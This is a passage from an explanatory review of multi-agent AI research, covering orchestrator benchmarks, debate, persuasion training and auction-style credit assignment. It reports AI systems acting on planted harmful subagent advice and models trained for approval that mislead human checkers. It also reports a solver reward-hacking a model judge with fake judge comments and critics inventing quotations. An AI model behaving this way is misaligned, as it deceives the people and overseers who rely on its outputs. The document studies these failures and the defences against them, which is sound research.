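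### Acting on a contradicted answer

TrustFork, the benchmark in that paper, has 1,890 tasks based on 30 risky situations. In each task, the orchestrator has four subagents. Three serve the user, and the fourth has a private instruction to ignore the risk, pursue the harm or seek authority. The orchestrator can't inspect or change the files itself, so every change goes through a subagent it has authorised. The researchers tested eight models as orchestrators in up to three harnesses each, for a total of 16 systems and 27,826 valid runs.

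When another subagent contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator still acted on the risky answer in 72.0% of cases, averaged over the 16 systems. The rate ranged from 48.0% to 100%.

In the OpenCode harness, Kimi-K3 and Kimi-K2.6 did the least harm of the eight orchestrators, yet they acted on the contradicted answer in 92% and 100% of cases. The quality of the answers alone didn't determine how often an orchestrator did this. GPT-5.6-Sol received slightly riskier answers than the cheaper GPT-5.6-Luna but acted on contradicted ones less often (48.6% against 75.1%).

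The 72.0% covers only runs in which a contradiction arose. When OpenCode orchestrators could choose how many subagents to ask, 73.2% of tasks produced no evidence against any answer. The paper classifies only 760 of the 27,826 runs as "authority persists after contradiction". The researchers also planted the risky subagent, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary subagents give dangerous advice. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged the runs, and on a sample of 96 it agreed with human experts 92.7% of the time about whether the risky subagent had kept control despite a contradiction.

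Asking more subagents partly helped. Among OpenCode tasks with at least one unsafe answer, orchestrators adopted unsafe advice 63.8% of the time when they chose whom to ask and 33.5% when they had to ask all four. But the share of tasks in which the risk spread fell by only five percentage points. The extra answers contradicted the risky one more often (35.2% of tasks, up from 16.2%) but also supported it more often (64.5%, up from 39.0%).

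When the orchestrator consulted all four subagents, a safer answer was available in 84.0% of the tasks in which one answer recommended a dangerous action, but that safer answer decided the outcome in only 25.0%. Most of these failures therefore happened when the orchestrator chose between answers, and a better set of subagents alone would not have prevented them.

Corrections worked best when they came early. If the orchestrator corrected itself before the first action, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks, and in 56.5% if it corrected itself later. Late corrections may have been more common in harder tasks, which would exaggerate the difference. Once a dangerous action was complete, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases.

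A harness can also fail to deliver evidence to the orchestrator. The orchestrator could see a safer answer in 65.6% of tasks under OpenCode, 51.3% under Pi and 20.0% under OpenClaw. In one OpenClaw run, the orchestrator asked one subagent to inspect a software package and another to install it. The inspection report never arrived because of a request limit, and the second subagent installed the package without it.

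### What a label changes

A false label is an easy way to give a subagent more influence over an orchestrator, because it doesn't require changing the underlying model. Some TrustFork tasks correctly label which subagents belong to the orchestrator's own model family, and others reverse the labels. Orchestrators obtained the risky answer in 25.9% of tasks with true labels and 74.6% with reversed ones. The effect on their final actions was smaller. The risky answer governed execution in 18.1% of tasks with true labels and 25.3% with reversed ones.

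Labeling subagents "frontier" or "efficient" mainly affected which one the orchestrator asked first. Swapping the labels raised the share of tasks where it asked the risky subagent first from 12.3% to 33.9%. Model names still mattered after evidence against an answer had arrived. At that stage, swapping the displayed names of two subagents raised adoption of the answer from 58.0% to 69.9%.

The label may not explain all of these differences. In the paired examples that Mao and colleagues print, the set of models behind the labels changes along with the label, and that change could also affect which models the orchestrator queries and what they return.

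The researchers tested three defences, using only Minimax-M3 as the orchestrator: hiding the labels, proving to the orchestrator that the labels were genuine, and requiring a check before any change to the files. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 scores (eight measures in each of three harnesses), including how readily the orchestrator revised its conclusions given new evidence. The final harm score, on a scale from 0 to 100, improved in only one harness.

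| Defence | Harm under OpenCode | Harm under OpenClaw | Harm under Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Labels hidden | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 |
| Labels proved genuine | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Check before changes | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

Proving the labels genuine increased harm in all three harnesses, though barely in OpenClaw. A genuine label identifies the model, but a well-known model can still have bad instructions or data.

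### Herding and self-preference

Agents can also choose an answer by voting, without an orchestrator. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave graduate-level science questions to a group of four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model could propose an answer or vote for an existing one. Normally, the models couldn't see who had written each answer or what votes had been cast so far.

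Showing the names increased self-preference. The share of GPT-5's votes that went to its own answers rose from 81.0% to 88.4%, and its answer won 40.9% of the time, up from 29.8%. Ties rose from 14.1% to 23.2%. Showing the votes so far caused herding, in which agents follow earlier votes. The answer that received the first vote won 67.8% of the time, up from 54.1%, and some models cited the majority as a reason for their choice.

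Other agents defer to their peers too much. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, studied debates between copies of the same model, in which each agent saw one other agent's answer and could then revise its own. They measured how often an agent that disagreed with its peer switched to the peer's answer (conformity) and how often it repeated its own (obstinacy).

In their model of the debate, an agent has a score for each possible answer and chooses answers in proportion to their scores. After each round, it adds a weight *w*(own) to the score of its own last answer and *w*(peer) to the score of its peer's. If *b* is the score before this update, then

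conformity − obstinacy = [*b*(peer) − *b*(own) + *w*(peer) − *w*(own)] / (total of all scores after the update)

The difference in *b* reflects what the agent believes about the question, and the difference in *w* reflects who gave the answer. Suppose there are only two answers, and an agent starts with a score of 3 for its own and 1 for its peer's. If it adds 1 to its own and 5 to its peer's, the scores become 4 and 6, and it switches 60% of the time. If it adds 1 to each, the scores become 4 and 2, and it switches 33% of the time.

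Conformity was usually higher than obstinacy in the four models tested, which had 7 to 32 billion parameters. For the largest, Qwen2.5-32B, the gap on a general knowledge test was 0.608. When the researchers removed the labels that marked answers as the agent's own or a peer's, the gap fell to 0.024. Because the agents were copies of one model, neither answer deserved extra weight on average, so an unbiased debate should produce a gap near zero.

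In a group of different models, an agent's name can be useful evidence, since some models are right more often than others. Hiding names prevents undue deference but also discards this information, which a Bayesian method could use to weight each agent's answers by its past accuracy.

A unanimous group can overturn even a strong model's correct answer. In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, Xu, An and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 4,838 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then in conversations where the other agents promoted a false answer. GPT-5 was wrong 17.6% of the time alone and 41.6% of the time in the most damaging kind of conversation. In those conversations, it changed 31.0% of the answers it had got right alone.

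The researchers also asked some questions again later, giving the model only a summary of the discussion. In one version of the test, GPT-5 lost 27.4% of its correct answers during the conversation but only 3.0% when asked later. For the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the loss grew from 61.7% to 85.1%. Warnings in the prompt and extra training reduced the effect by an average of 74.4%. But the group in this test was always wrong, so an agent that never changed its mind would have scored perfectly, even though it would also reject good corrections in ordinary work.

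### When a group beats its best member

Voting works best when the agents are about equally good and make independent mistakes. Three agents that are each right 70% of the time reach the right answer by majority vote 78% of the time. If two of them copy the first, the figure drops to 70%. If one agent is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, the majority is right only 79% of the time, so the group would do better to follow its best agent.

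The group of models that Tian and colleagues studied roughly matched its best member. It answered 87.4% of the science questions correctly, against 85.9% for Gemini, a difference of three questions out of 198. It scored slightly higher than the best model on a test of following instructions and slightly lower on a test of reasoning about stories. None of these differences was statistically significant.

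Matching the best member is still useful when nobody knows in advance which member that is. Gemini was the best single model on two of the tests but scored only 66.0% on the instructions test, where the group scored 88.0%. For 95.5% of the science questions, at least one of the four models had the right answer, so the group lost about eight percentage points by choosing a wrong answer when a right one was available.

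Groups have a clearer advantage when a task divides into parts. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 tasks, such as downloading batches of files, comparing long documents and filling in tables from web searches. The orchestrators had to assign all the work to subagents running on six cheaper models. Claude Haiku 4.5 was tested in both roles. Working alone, it averaged 23.8 points, and the best of the six averaged 24.4. Leading a team, Haiku averaged 33.1. But its team did worse than Haiku alone on downloading files and on finding the causes of system failures.

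GPT-5.4 was the best orchestrator, with an average score of 50.5. Gao and colleagues did not test GPT-5.4 alone, so its score doesn't show how much the team added. Running more subagents at once didn't reliably help. Kimi K2.5 ran the most at once and averaged 32.8, while Gemini 3 Flash ran a moderate number, saved the most time and averaged 38.6. Another model rated each part of the orchestrators' work, and they scored lowest on combining the subagents' results.

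A group can also do better when an outside check decides between answers. *AutoSwarm* (2026) describes a programming task in which a specialist subagent first made the same mistake as an agent working alone. Tests exposed the mistake, the specialist repaired it, and the supervising agent confirmed the repair. In a crafting puzzle, the lone agent burned its only log into charcoal and declared the goal impossible. The team's specialist recognised that the puzzle required planks, and the supervising agent followed its plan. Because the researchers selected these cases, the examples illustrate how a team can help but not how often it does.

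### Training the orchestrator

Access to other models can make a strong model worse if it chooses them badly. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) tested GPT-5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. GPT-5 scored 35.1% with tools such as web search, but only 21.2% when it could also call other models. It sent most of its calls to the weaker GPT-5-mini.

In a pilot with 300 questions, GPT-5 chose itself or GPT-5-mini 98% of the time. Su and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards its own model family. GPT-5 was also told to minimize cost, though, so it may have picked GPT-5-mini for its price. The small open model Qwen3-8B, given the same instructions, chose GPT-5 73% of the time, which looks more like deference to the strongest model.

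Su and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B as an orchestrator. They gave no reward to runs that failed to solve the task, and rewarded successful runs for correctness, low cost, speed and use of the user's preferred tools, weighted by how much the user cared about each. They scaled each quantity from 0 to 1 across a batch of attempts.

For example, suppose a user gives correctness a weight of 1, cost a weight of 0.5 and everything else a weight of 0. In a batch of three attempts, the first is correct and costs 10 cents, the second is correct and costs 30 cents, and the third is wrong and costs 5 cents. The first earns 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4, the second earns 1 and the third earns 0, so a lower cost helps only if the answer is correct.

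The trained orchestrator scored 37.1% on the exam, while the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 30.6% with the same helpers. The trained orchestrator also beat GPT-5 with tools by two points, at less than a third of the cost. It spread its calls more evenly across the available models and tools.

Rewarding an orchestrator for following user preferences addresses alignment separately from correctness. In one training example, an employee with confidential files wants to avoid outside services, so even a correct answer from one would be misaligned for this user. On a version of the exam that also scored how well orchestrators followed such preferences, the trained model got 46.7 and the next best, Claude Opus 4.1, got 40.2. But the reward counts calls to preferred tools, so an orchestrator could in principle get a higher reward by calling them unnecessarily.

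A similar problem arose when the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 to direct many subagents in parallel. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes two opposite failures. In "serial collapse", the orchestrator does everything itself even when delegation would help. A bonus for creating subagents counters this, but it can lead to "spurious parallelism", in which the orchestrator collects the bonus by creating many subagents without dividing the task in a useful way. Moonshot therefore added a bonus for finished subtasks:

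*r* = *λ*₁*r*(parallel) + *λ*₂*r*(finish) + *r*(performance)

Here *r*(parallel) rewards creating subagents, *r*(finish) rewards completing their subtasks, and *r*(performance) rewards the quality of the final result. The weights *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ shrink to zero during training. Otherwise, an orchestrator might keep creating easy subtasks because completing them is rewarded.

Moonshot also limited the time a run could take, measured by its longest chain of steps. If the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents, which need 10, 12 and 20 steps, that stage counts as 21 steps, although the orchestrator and subagents take 43 in total. Adding a fourth subagent saves time only if it takes over some of the 20-step job.

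The subagents did not change during this training. According to the technical report, whether the final answer is correct doesn't show whether each subagent was right. Training them on the final result could therefore reward bad work or penalise good work. For the same reason, it is hard to trace a failure to one agent.

According to the launch post from Kimi, Moonshot's AI service, K2.5 can use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls, and running them in parallel can make a task up to 4.5 times faster. Its successor, K2.6, raised the limits to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026). OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also run agents in parallel, but Zhang found no public statement of whether their makers train them to coordinate. None of the studies in Zhang's survey, which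 runs to May 2026, explicitly trained an orchestrator to decide when to stop.

*From Delegation to Coordination* (November 2026) drops the hand-set bonuses and penalties for delegation. It trains the main agent and its subagents together on the final result, and divides the credit according to what each subagent's report contributed. An orchestrator trained this way earns no separate bonus for needless delegation, but the training now shapes the competing subagents as well as the orchestrator that decides between them.

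## Does training competitors to win make them right or only convincing?

Training a model to win a judge's approval usually makes it more convincing. It also makes the model more accurate if the contest's rules make being right the easiest way to win. The orchestrators in TrustFork chose among subagents that nobody had trained to be chosen. Other researchers have trained models to win and measured their truthfulness separately.

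### Winning customers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each text was based on a product description, a candidate's biography or a news article. The model wrote two versions, and twenty simulated people each chose the one they preferred. GPT-4o-mini played all twenty, using a different life story for each. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the majority's choice. In a second method, text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

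GPT-4o checked each text against its source for false or harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback, which on average produced slightly more wins than the simpler method. A win rate of 50% means the audience liked the trained and untrained versions equally.

| Setting | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Misleading texts before training | Misleading texts after training |
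|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading texts became more common in five of the six cases, although the prompts told the models to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description named no material. Another raised a bombing's death toll from at least 78 to 80.

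Some of the increases are small, such as Qwen's in sales, which amounts to about four more misleading pitches out of 1,024. Deception and win rates also didn't rise together. Under the simpler method, Llama won 56.3% of sales contests with almost no extra misrepresentation, while Qwen's misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4% and its win rate stayed at about 50%. The results show that falsehoods can become more common when training rewards only approval, but they don't show that the falsehoods caused the wins.

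The results also depend on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and education instead of life stories, the models again learned to win, but disinformation in the election texts did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. In a test with real people, the trained Llama's pitches won 56.2% of 925 comparisons, close to the simulated figure, which supports using the simulation to measure persuasion for that model and task. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may know enough to penalise a fabrication.

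The simulated audience had little chance of spotting false claims, because it saw the two texts but not the source. It could not tell an invented material from a real one, and the rival text could not include a correction.

### Convincing people in three minutes

People can accept wrong answers even when they have the source in front of them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns to imitate people's ratings and a language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

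One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Experienced readers could consult the passage, which was about 5,000 tokens long, and had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. After the model was trained on general chatbot preferences, readers approved its answers 9.4 percentage points more often, but its accuracy barely improved. They accepted 46.7% of its wrong answers before the training and 70.2% afterwards.

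Wen and colleagues trained a second model to write programs. They had noticed that people check a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem. Students with programming experience then had ten minutes to check each program. After training, the share of programs the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

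The trained model's wrong programs could pass every test a student wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests. The programs were also harder to read, so the students depended more on testing. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, but only the untrained model's program failed any of the student's tests. The question-answering model became better at inventing plausible evidence and keeping its argument consistent. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other.

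When Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for actual correctness, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often. The flawed reward therefore seems to have caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. The models were small, with about 7 billion weights, and people with more time might have caught more of the errors.

### An opponent who answers back

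*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two AI agents to argue with each other in front of a human judge. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than the truth in such a debate.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. Two debaters had the story and argued for different answers, while the judge saw only the debate. Software marked quotations as verified if they matched the text. For comparison, judges also answered questions after questioning a single adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half of the time, or with no help. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after questioning the adviser and 60% with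 no help. For model judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%.

To make debaters more persuasive, the researchers had them write up to sixteen versions of each argument and kept the one that another model, without access to the story, predicted the judge would favour. Judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive.

Part of this difference is arithmetic. Suppose an adviser is right half the time, and convinces the judge 80% of the time when right and 40% of the time when wrong. The judge then reaches the right answer in 80% of the cases where the adviser is right and 60% of the cases where the adviser is wrong, or 70% overall. If the adviser becomes more persuasive and the figures rise to 95% and 75%, the judge's accuracy drops to 60%. If the adviser always convinces the judge, accuracy falls to 50%.

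In a debate, both sides become more persuasive, so only the difference between them matters. Khan and colleagues gave each debater one rating for arguing correct answers, *E*(correct), and another for arguing incorrect ones, *E*(incorrect). They used the Elo system, which also ranks chess players. When a model debates a copy of itself, the ratings predict that the judge will be right with probability

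1 / (1 + 10^((*E*(incorrect) − *E*(correct))/400))

A 100-point rating advantage gives the correct side a 64% chance of winning, and a 200-point advantage gives it a 76% chance. Raising both sides' ratings equally doesn't change these chances. Accuracy improved in the experiment because the extra persuasiveness helped the correct side more than the incorrect one.

The formula doesn't guarantee that. Khan and colleagues think their result depends on verified quotations, because a debater could otherwise invent a story to fit the wrong answer and the judge couldn't check it. They also only selected debaters for winning and didn't train them to win. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) did train debaters to win, and reported the first case in which such training made judges more accurate, again with reading questions.

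Style can sway judges even when they hear both sides. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early framing of the case. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent person. The effect may be smaller for ordinary rhetoric, because the researchers kept only debates in which the style had swayed at least one AI judge. The effects might cancel out if both sides used these tricks equally well, but training would still reward each debater for using them.

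The judge's existing beliefs matter too. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) analyses conversations in which language models argued for true or false claims. True and false claims were equally persuasive to people who had little confidence in their own answers. False claims were less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth, but confidence was a weak safeguard, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

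### Putting correctness in the reward

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained models to convince a weaker checker, a small model that learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A "helpful" solver learned to produce correct solutions that the checker accepted, and a "sneaky" solver learned to produce incorrect ones that fooled it.

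The helpful solver became more accurate, and the checker became harder to fool. People with limited time got better at judging the helpful solver's work but worse at judging the sneaky solver's. Both solvers had to convince the same kind of checker, so the difference between them came from the reward, which required right answers from the helpful solver and wrong answers from the sneaky one.

This training needs known answers, but debate was proposed for questions that people can't judge directly, where such answers may not exist.

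### Training against a model judge

Developers increasingly use a language model as the judge because human ratings are slow and expensive. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) examines what a stronger model learns from a weaker judge. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve difficult mathematics problems. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether each answer was correct, and the solver's reward was the share of votes that marked its answer correct. The researchers had the true answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

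With no opponent, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver had learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or another participant. About 90% of its solutions contained these comments by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

The researchers then trained the same model to act as a critic too, and rewarded the critic with the votes that the solver lost. If six of the eight votes accept a solution, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. This may matter more in practice, because without known answers developers can't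 see when accuracy starts to fall and don't know when to stop training.

The critic did not become honest. Its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did. In early trials, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every contest, because the judge favoured length. A limit of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that, without such restrictions, debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge by default. When they deliberately weakened the judge, the critic often made up quotations from the solution. Allowing the solver to reply partly compensated for the weaker judge.

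In another test, the solver was told to give wrong answers. Training it to win the judge's approval still raised its accuracy to about the same peak, apparently because solving the problem was easier than defending an error. El and Zou told their models to be truthful, but training made most of them less truthful. In both experiments, the reward had more influence than the instruction.

Competition alone did not protect the judge from being exploited. The solver learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions side by side, with no critique, than when it saw one solution at a time. El and Zou's audiences made the same kind of comparison. The critic helped because it could point the judge to a specific mistake.

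Kenton and colleagues also found that what the solver learned from the judge's votes carried over to new problems better than what it learned from the true answers. They suggest that a solver can exploit the same weakness in a judge on almost any problem, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to each. Persuasion would then be easier to learn than accuracy, and that difference makes capture possible.

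### Do the older results hold for newer models?

Selecting for a judge's approval can still reduce accuracy in newer models. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this without training any models in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote many solutions to each problem, and a weaker open model judged them. On programming problems, favouring the solutions the judge liked best raised the win rate but lowered accuracy. On a set of visual puzzles, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 points. So the harm depends on how well the judge's preferences match correctness in a given task.

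Adding a critic removed the harm on the programming problems, but selecting the most effective critiques added almost no further benefit. Kenton and colleagues seem to have found the reverse, since in their early trials a critic that did not learn was no better than none. A likely reason is that long training gives a solver time to find an unchanging critic's weaknesses, while picking the best of ten or twenty samples does not. Arcadia's main analysis covered only 28 questions, so it isn't conclusive.

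Debate also still helps judges, but only under certain conditions. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that a critic helped with code and logic only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Most of the gain came from the critic's opening position, and further rebuttals made little difference. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), by the same researchers, reports that debate improved on a single adviser in several current pairings, such as Claude Opus 4.6 debating and Opus 4.5 judging. The judge also needed a minimum level of ability.

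In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments, with no hidden text to quote from. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate but did not improve with a single adviser. People who start below 50% would improve just by guessing, so part of the gain is less impressive than it looks. The final accuracy is also far below the 88% in Khan and colleagues' experiment, where judges could rely on verified quotations, although the questions differed too.

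Among the model judges in the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of the small Gemma-3-4B from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, but this change was not statistically significant.

Using several judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three small models was barely more accurate than the best single judge (89.61% versus 89.55%) because the top judges made mostly the same mistakes. But in Carro and colleagues' study, when the researchers combined people's verdicts and gave more weight to confident ones, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

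The evidence on training is narrower than the evidence on judging. Kenton and colleagues trained debaters only on mathematics, using models much weaker than the best ones of late 2026. The researchers expect a model judge to have more trouble telling sound arguments from merely plausible ones when a question involves values or has no clear answer. An experiment on such questions would also need an independent way to measure whether the winner was right.

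## Can the rules of a competition make honest bids pay?

Rules can reward honest bids by charging the winner for control and then paying it for what it achieves. A subsystem then loses money if it wins by bidding more than its turn earns. In the contest model where a worse subsystem captured control, that subsystem could raise its bid more easily than its rival could. An auction removes this advantage by charging every bidder in the same currency.

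### Rules that pay one another

*Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* (Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber) traces the idea to John Holland's 1985 classifier systems. A classifier is a simple rule with a condition and an action, such as "if the path ahead is blocked, turn left". Every rule whose condition fits the situation bids an amount based on its strength, a number that works like a bank balance. The highest bidders act and pay their bids to the rules that acted just before them. An outside critic adds to the strength of the rules that are active when something useful happens.

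Holland called this the bucket brigade, because rewards pass backwards from rule to rule. Suppose rules A, B and C act in that order. Each starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of its strength, and C earns a reward of 50 at the end. After the first run, only C has gained strength, rising to 140. On the second run, C bids 14, which goes to B and raises it to 104. On the third run, B bids 10.4, which raises A to 100.4. A has now gained from the reward, although the critic never rewarded it directly.

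The scheme has two weaknesses. Bids depend on strength, so a rule that gained strength in one situation bids high in every other situation that fits its condition. Holland's system also lets rules gain strength that no other rule has paid, which causes inflation. Two rules that keep undoing each other's work might both grow strong without earning any reward.

### Owning the right to act

Baum (1999), in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents*, presented a stricter market called the Hayek machine, after the economist Friedrich Hayek. One agent at a time owns the right to act. It sells that right to the highest bidder, who pays the full bid to the seller. An agent keeps any reward that arrives while it is the owner, so

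profit = reward + next owner's bid − own bid

An agent that buys at 6 and improves the situation enough to sell at 8 gains 2. If it spoils the situation and the next agent pays only 3, the first agent loses 3. Payments between agents only move money from one to another, so the agents as a group can gain no more than the rewards from outside, and they can't all grow rich while the task fails. A rich agent also need not bid high, because wealth and bids are separate numbers.

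The rules must enforce property rights as well as conserve money. Kwee and colleagues describe an earlier design by Schmidhuber that conserved money but did not strictly enforce property rights, so agents could steal from one another and use the money in ways that didn't help the system.

The Hayek machine was tested on Blocks World, a planning problem in which a program copies a stack of coloured blocks by moving blocks between other stacks. The machine learned to solve harder versions of the problem than any previous learning algorithm had. Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* reported that in an earlier version of the machine, prices came to estimate the future reward from using each agent.

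Baum's results were hard to reproduce. When Kwee and colleagues supplied five agents known to solve the problem, their version of the market reached stacks of 20 blocks within 800 attempts. It slowed down once agents could produce offspring, probably because the newcomers always won by bidding slightly more. When the market had to find its own agents, it stalled at stacks of five. Their version differed from Baum's in several ways, so this may not be a fair test of the original. It suggests, though, that rules that reward good agents may still fail to produce them.

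*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the Hayek machine with language-model agents. The agents all use the same model and differ only in their prompts, and most can do only part of a task, such as planning or checking. The system removes bankrupt agents and makes altered copies of rich ones. A new agent bids slightly more than the highest rival bid, which guarantees it one turn, and its bid then stays fixed. Fixed bids worked better than letting the model choose the bids, giving every agent the same bid, or using Holland's wealth-based bids. The paper relates this to Baum's finding that adjustable bids can cause speculative bubbles.

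Dishonest bids die out in this market, even though the agents don't choose to be honest. If a turn brings in 10, an agent that bids 12 loses 2 every time it wins, until it goes bankrupt. An agent that bids 6 gains 4, so the system copies it, and the copies win its turns by bidding slightly more than 6. This continues until the winning bid is just under 10. Qi and colleagues prove that surviving bids end up close to the best agent's value, provided that the same situations recur, payoffs don't change over time and good new agents keep appearing.

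In the best run on mathematics problems, agents built on Llama 3.1 8B improved from 15.9% to 57.0%. A single agent that could attempt whole problems scored 51.9%. But the average run reached only 43.9%, so the market usually did worse than the single agent. On financial research questions, the full system averaged 52.5%. Removing the auction reduced this to 48.0%, while removing the step that replaces failed agents with corrected ones reduced it to 26.0%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from replacing failed agents, and less from the auction.

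### Paying the second-highest bid

In the Hayek machine the winner pays its own bid, so it has a reason to bid less than its turn is worth. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) instead used second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

Suppose a turn is worth 0.9 to one subsystem and 0.7 to another, and both bid honestly. The first wins, pays the other's bid of 0.7 and gains 0.2. Any other bid above 0.7 would win at the same price, and any bid below 0.7 would lose and gain nothing. The second subsystem gains nothing, but it can't do better, because to win it would have to bid more than 0.9 and pay 0.9 for a turn worth 0.7.

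The argument works for any figures. If the turn is worth *v* to a subsystem and the highest rival bid is *p*, winning brings *v* − *p* and losing brings 0. The subsystem therefore gains from winning only when *v* is greater than *p*, and by bidding *v* it wins in those cases without needing to know *p*. If winners paid their own bids, the first subsystem would gain nothing by bidding its full value of 0.9, but it would gain 0.19 by bidding 0.71. It would have to estimate its rival's bid, and if its estimate was too low and it bid 0.65, the worse subsystem would win.

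When turns follow one another, Chang and colleagues define the value of a turn as the immediate reward plus the highest bid for the next turn, discounted for the delay. This can create a market bubble, because the winner of the next turn pays only the second-highest bid. If the two highest bids for the next turn are 0.9 and 0.7, the current subsystem receives 0.9 but the next winner pays 0.7, so nobody pays the remaining 0.2. The next winner could even bid 5 and still pay 0.7. The current subsystem would then value its own turn at around 5, and the error would spread to earlier turns.

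The remedy is to give every subsystem a duplicate that performs the same action. If both copies value the next turn at 0.9 and bid honestly, the two highest bids are equal, so the amount paid matches the amount received.

Duplicates also add competition, which can make bad but stable bids less likely during learning. Chang and colleagues give the example of a turn worth 1 to one subsystem and 2 to another, with bids of 100 and 0. The first wins, pays nothing and gains 1. The second could win only by paying 100 for something worth 2, so neither has a reason to change its bid. They prove that honest bidding is a Nash equilibrium, but not that it is the only one. Duplicates don't rule out the bad outcome, since one bid of 100 against three bids of 0 would be just as stable.

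In a test with four actions worth 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the version with duplicates learned bids closest to those values and made the best choices. A second test used a row of six positions with a reward at the right-hand end. When payments didn't balance, the subsystem for moving left came to outbid the one for moving right. Without duplicates, no version found the best route. The version that learned fastest had duplicates and set both the amount paid and the amount received to the second-highest bid.

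Even when honest bidding is the best strategy, bidders don't always discover this. *Participation, selection and indicative bidding in auctions with costly entry* (2026) reports that most human bids in second-price auctions were at or near the bidder's true valuation, but that people still overbid systematically. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) describes a similar tendency in small language models that picked a bid from a list. For several of these models, 40–48% of wrong answers were the highest bid on the list, compared with about 18% expected by chance.

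### A tournament with no price

The Conscious Turing Machine, Lenore and Manuel Blum's mathematical model of a global workspace, has more than ten million processors (*A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective*, 2021). At each step, every processor submits a piece of information and assigns it a number for importance. The size of this number is the bid. The machine selects one piece through a knockout tournament and broadcasts it to all the processors. The winning processor gives up nothing in return.

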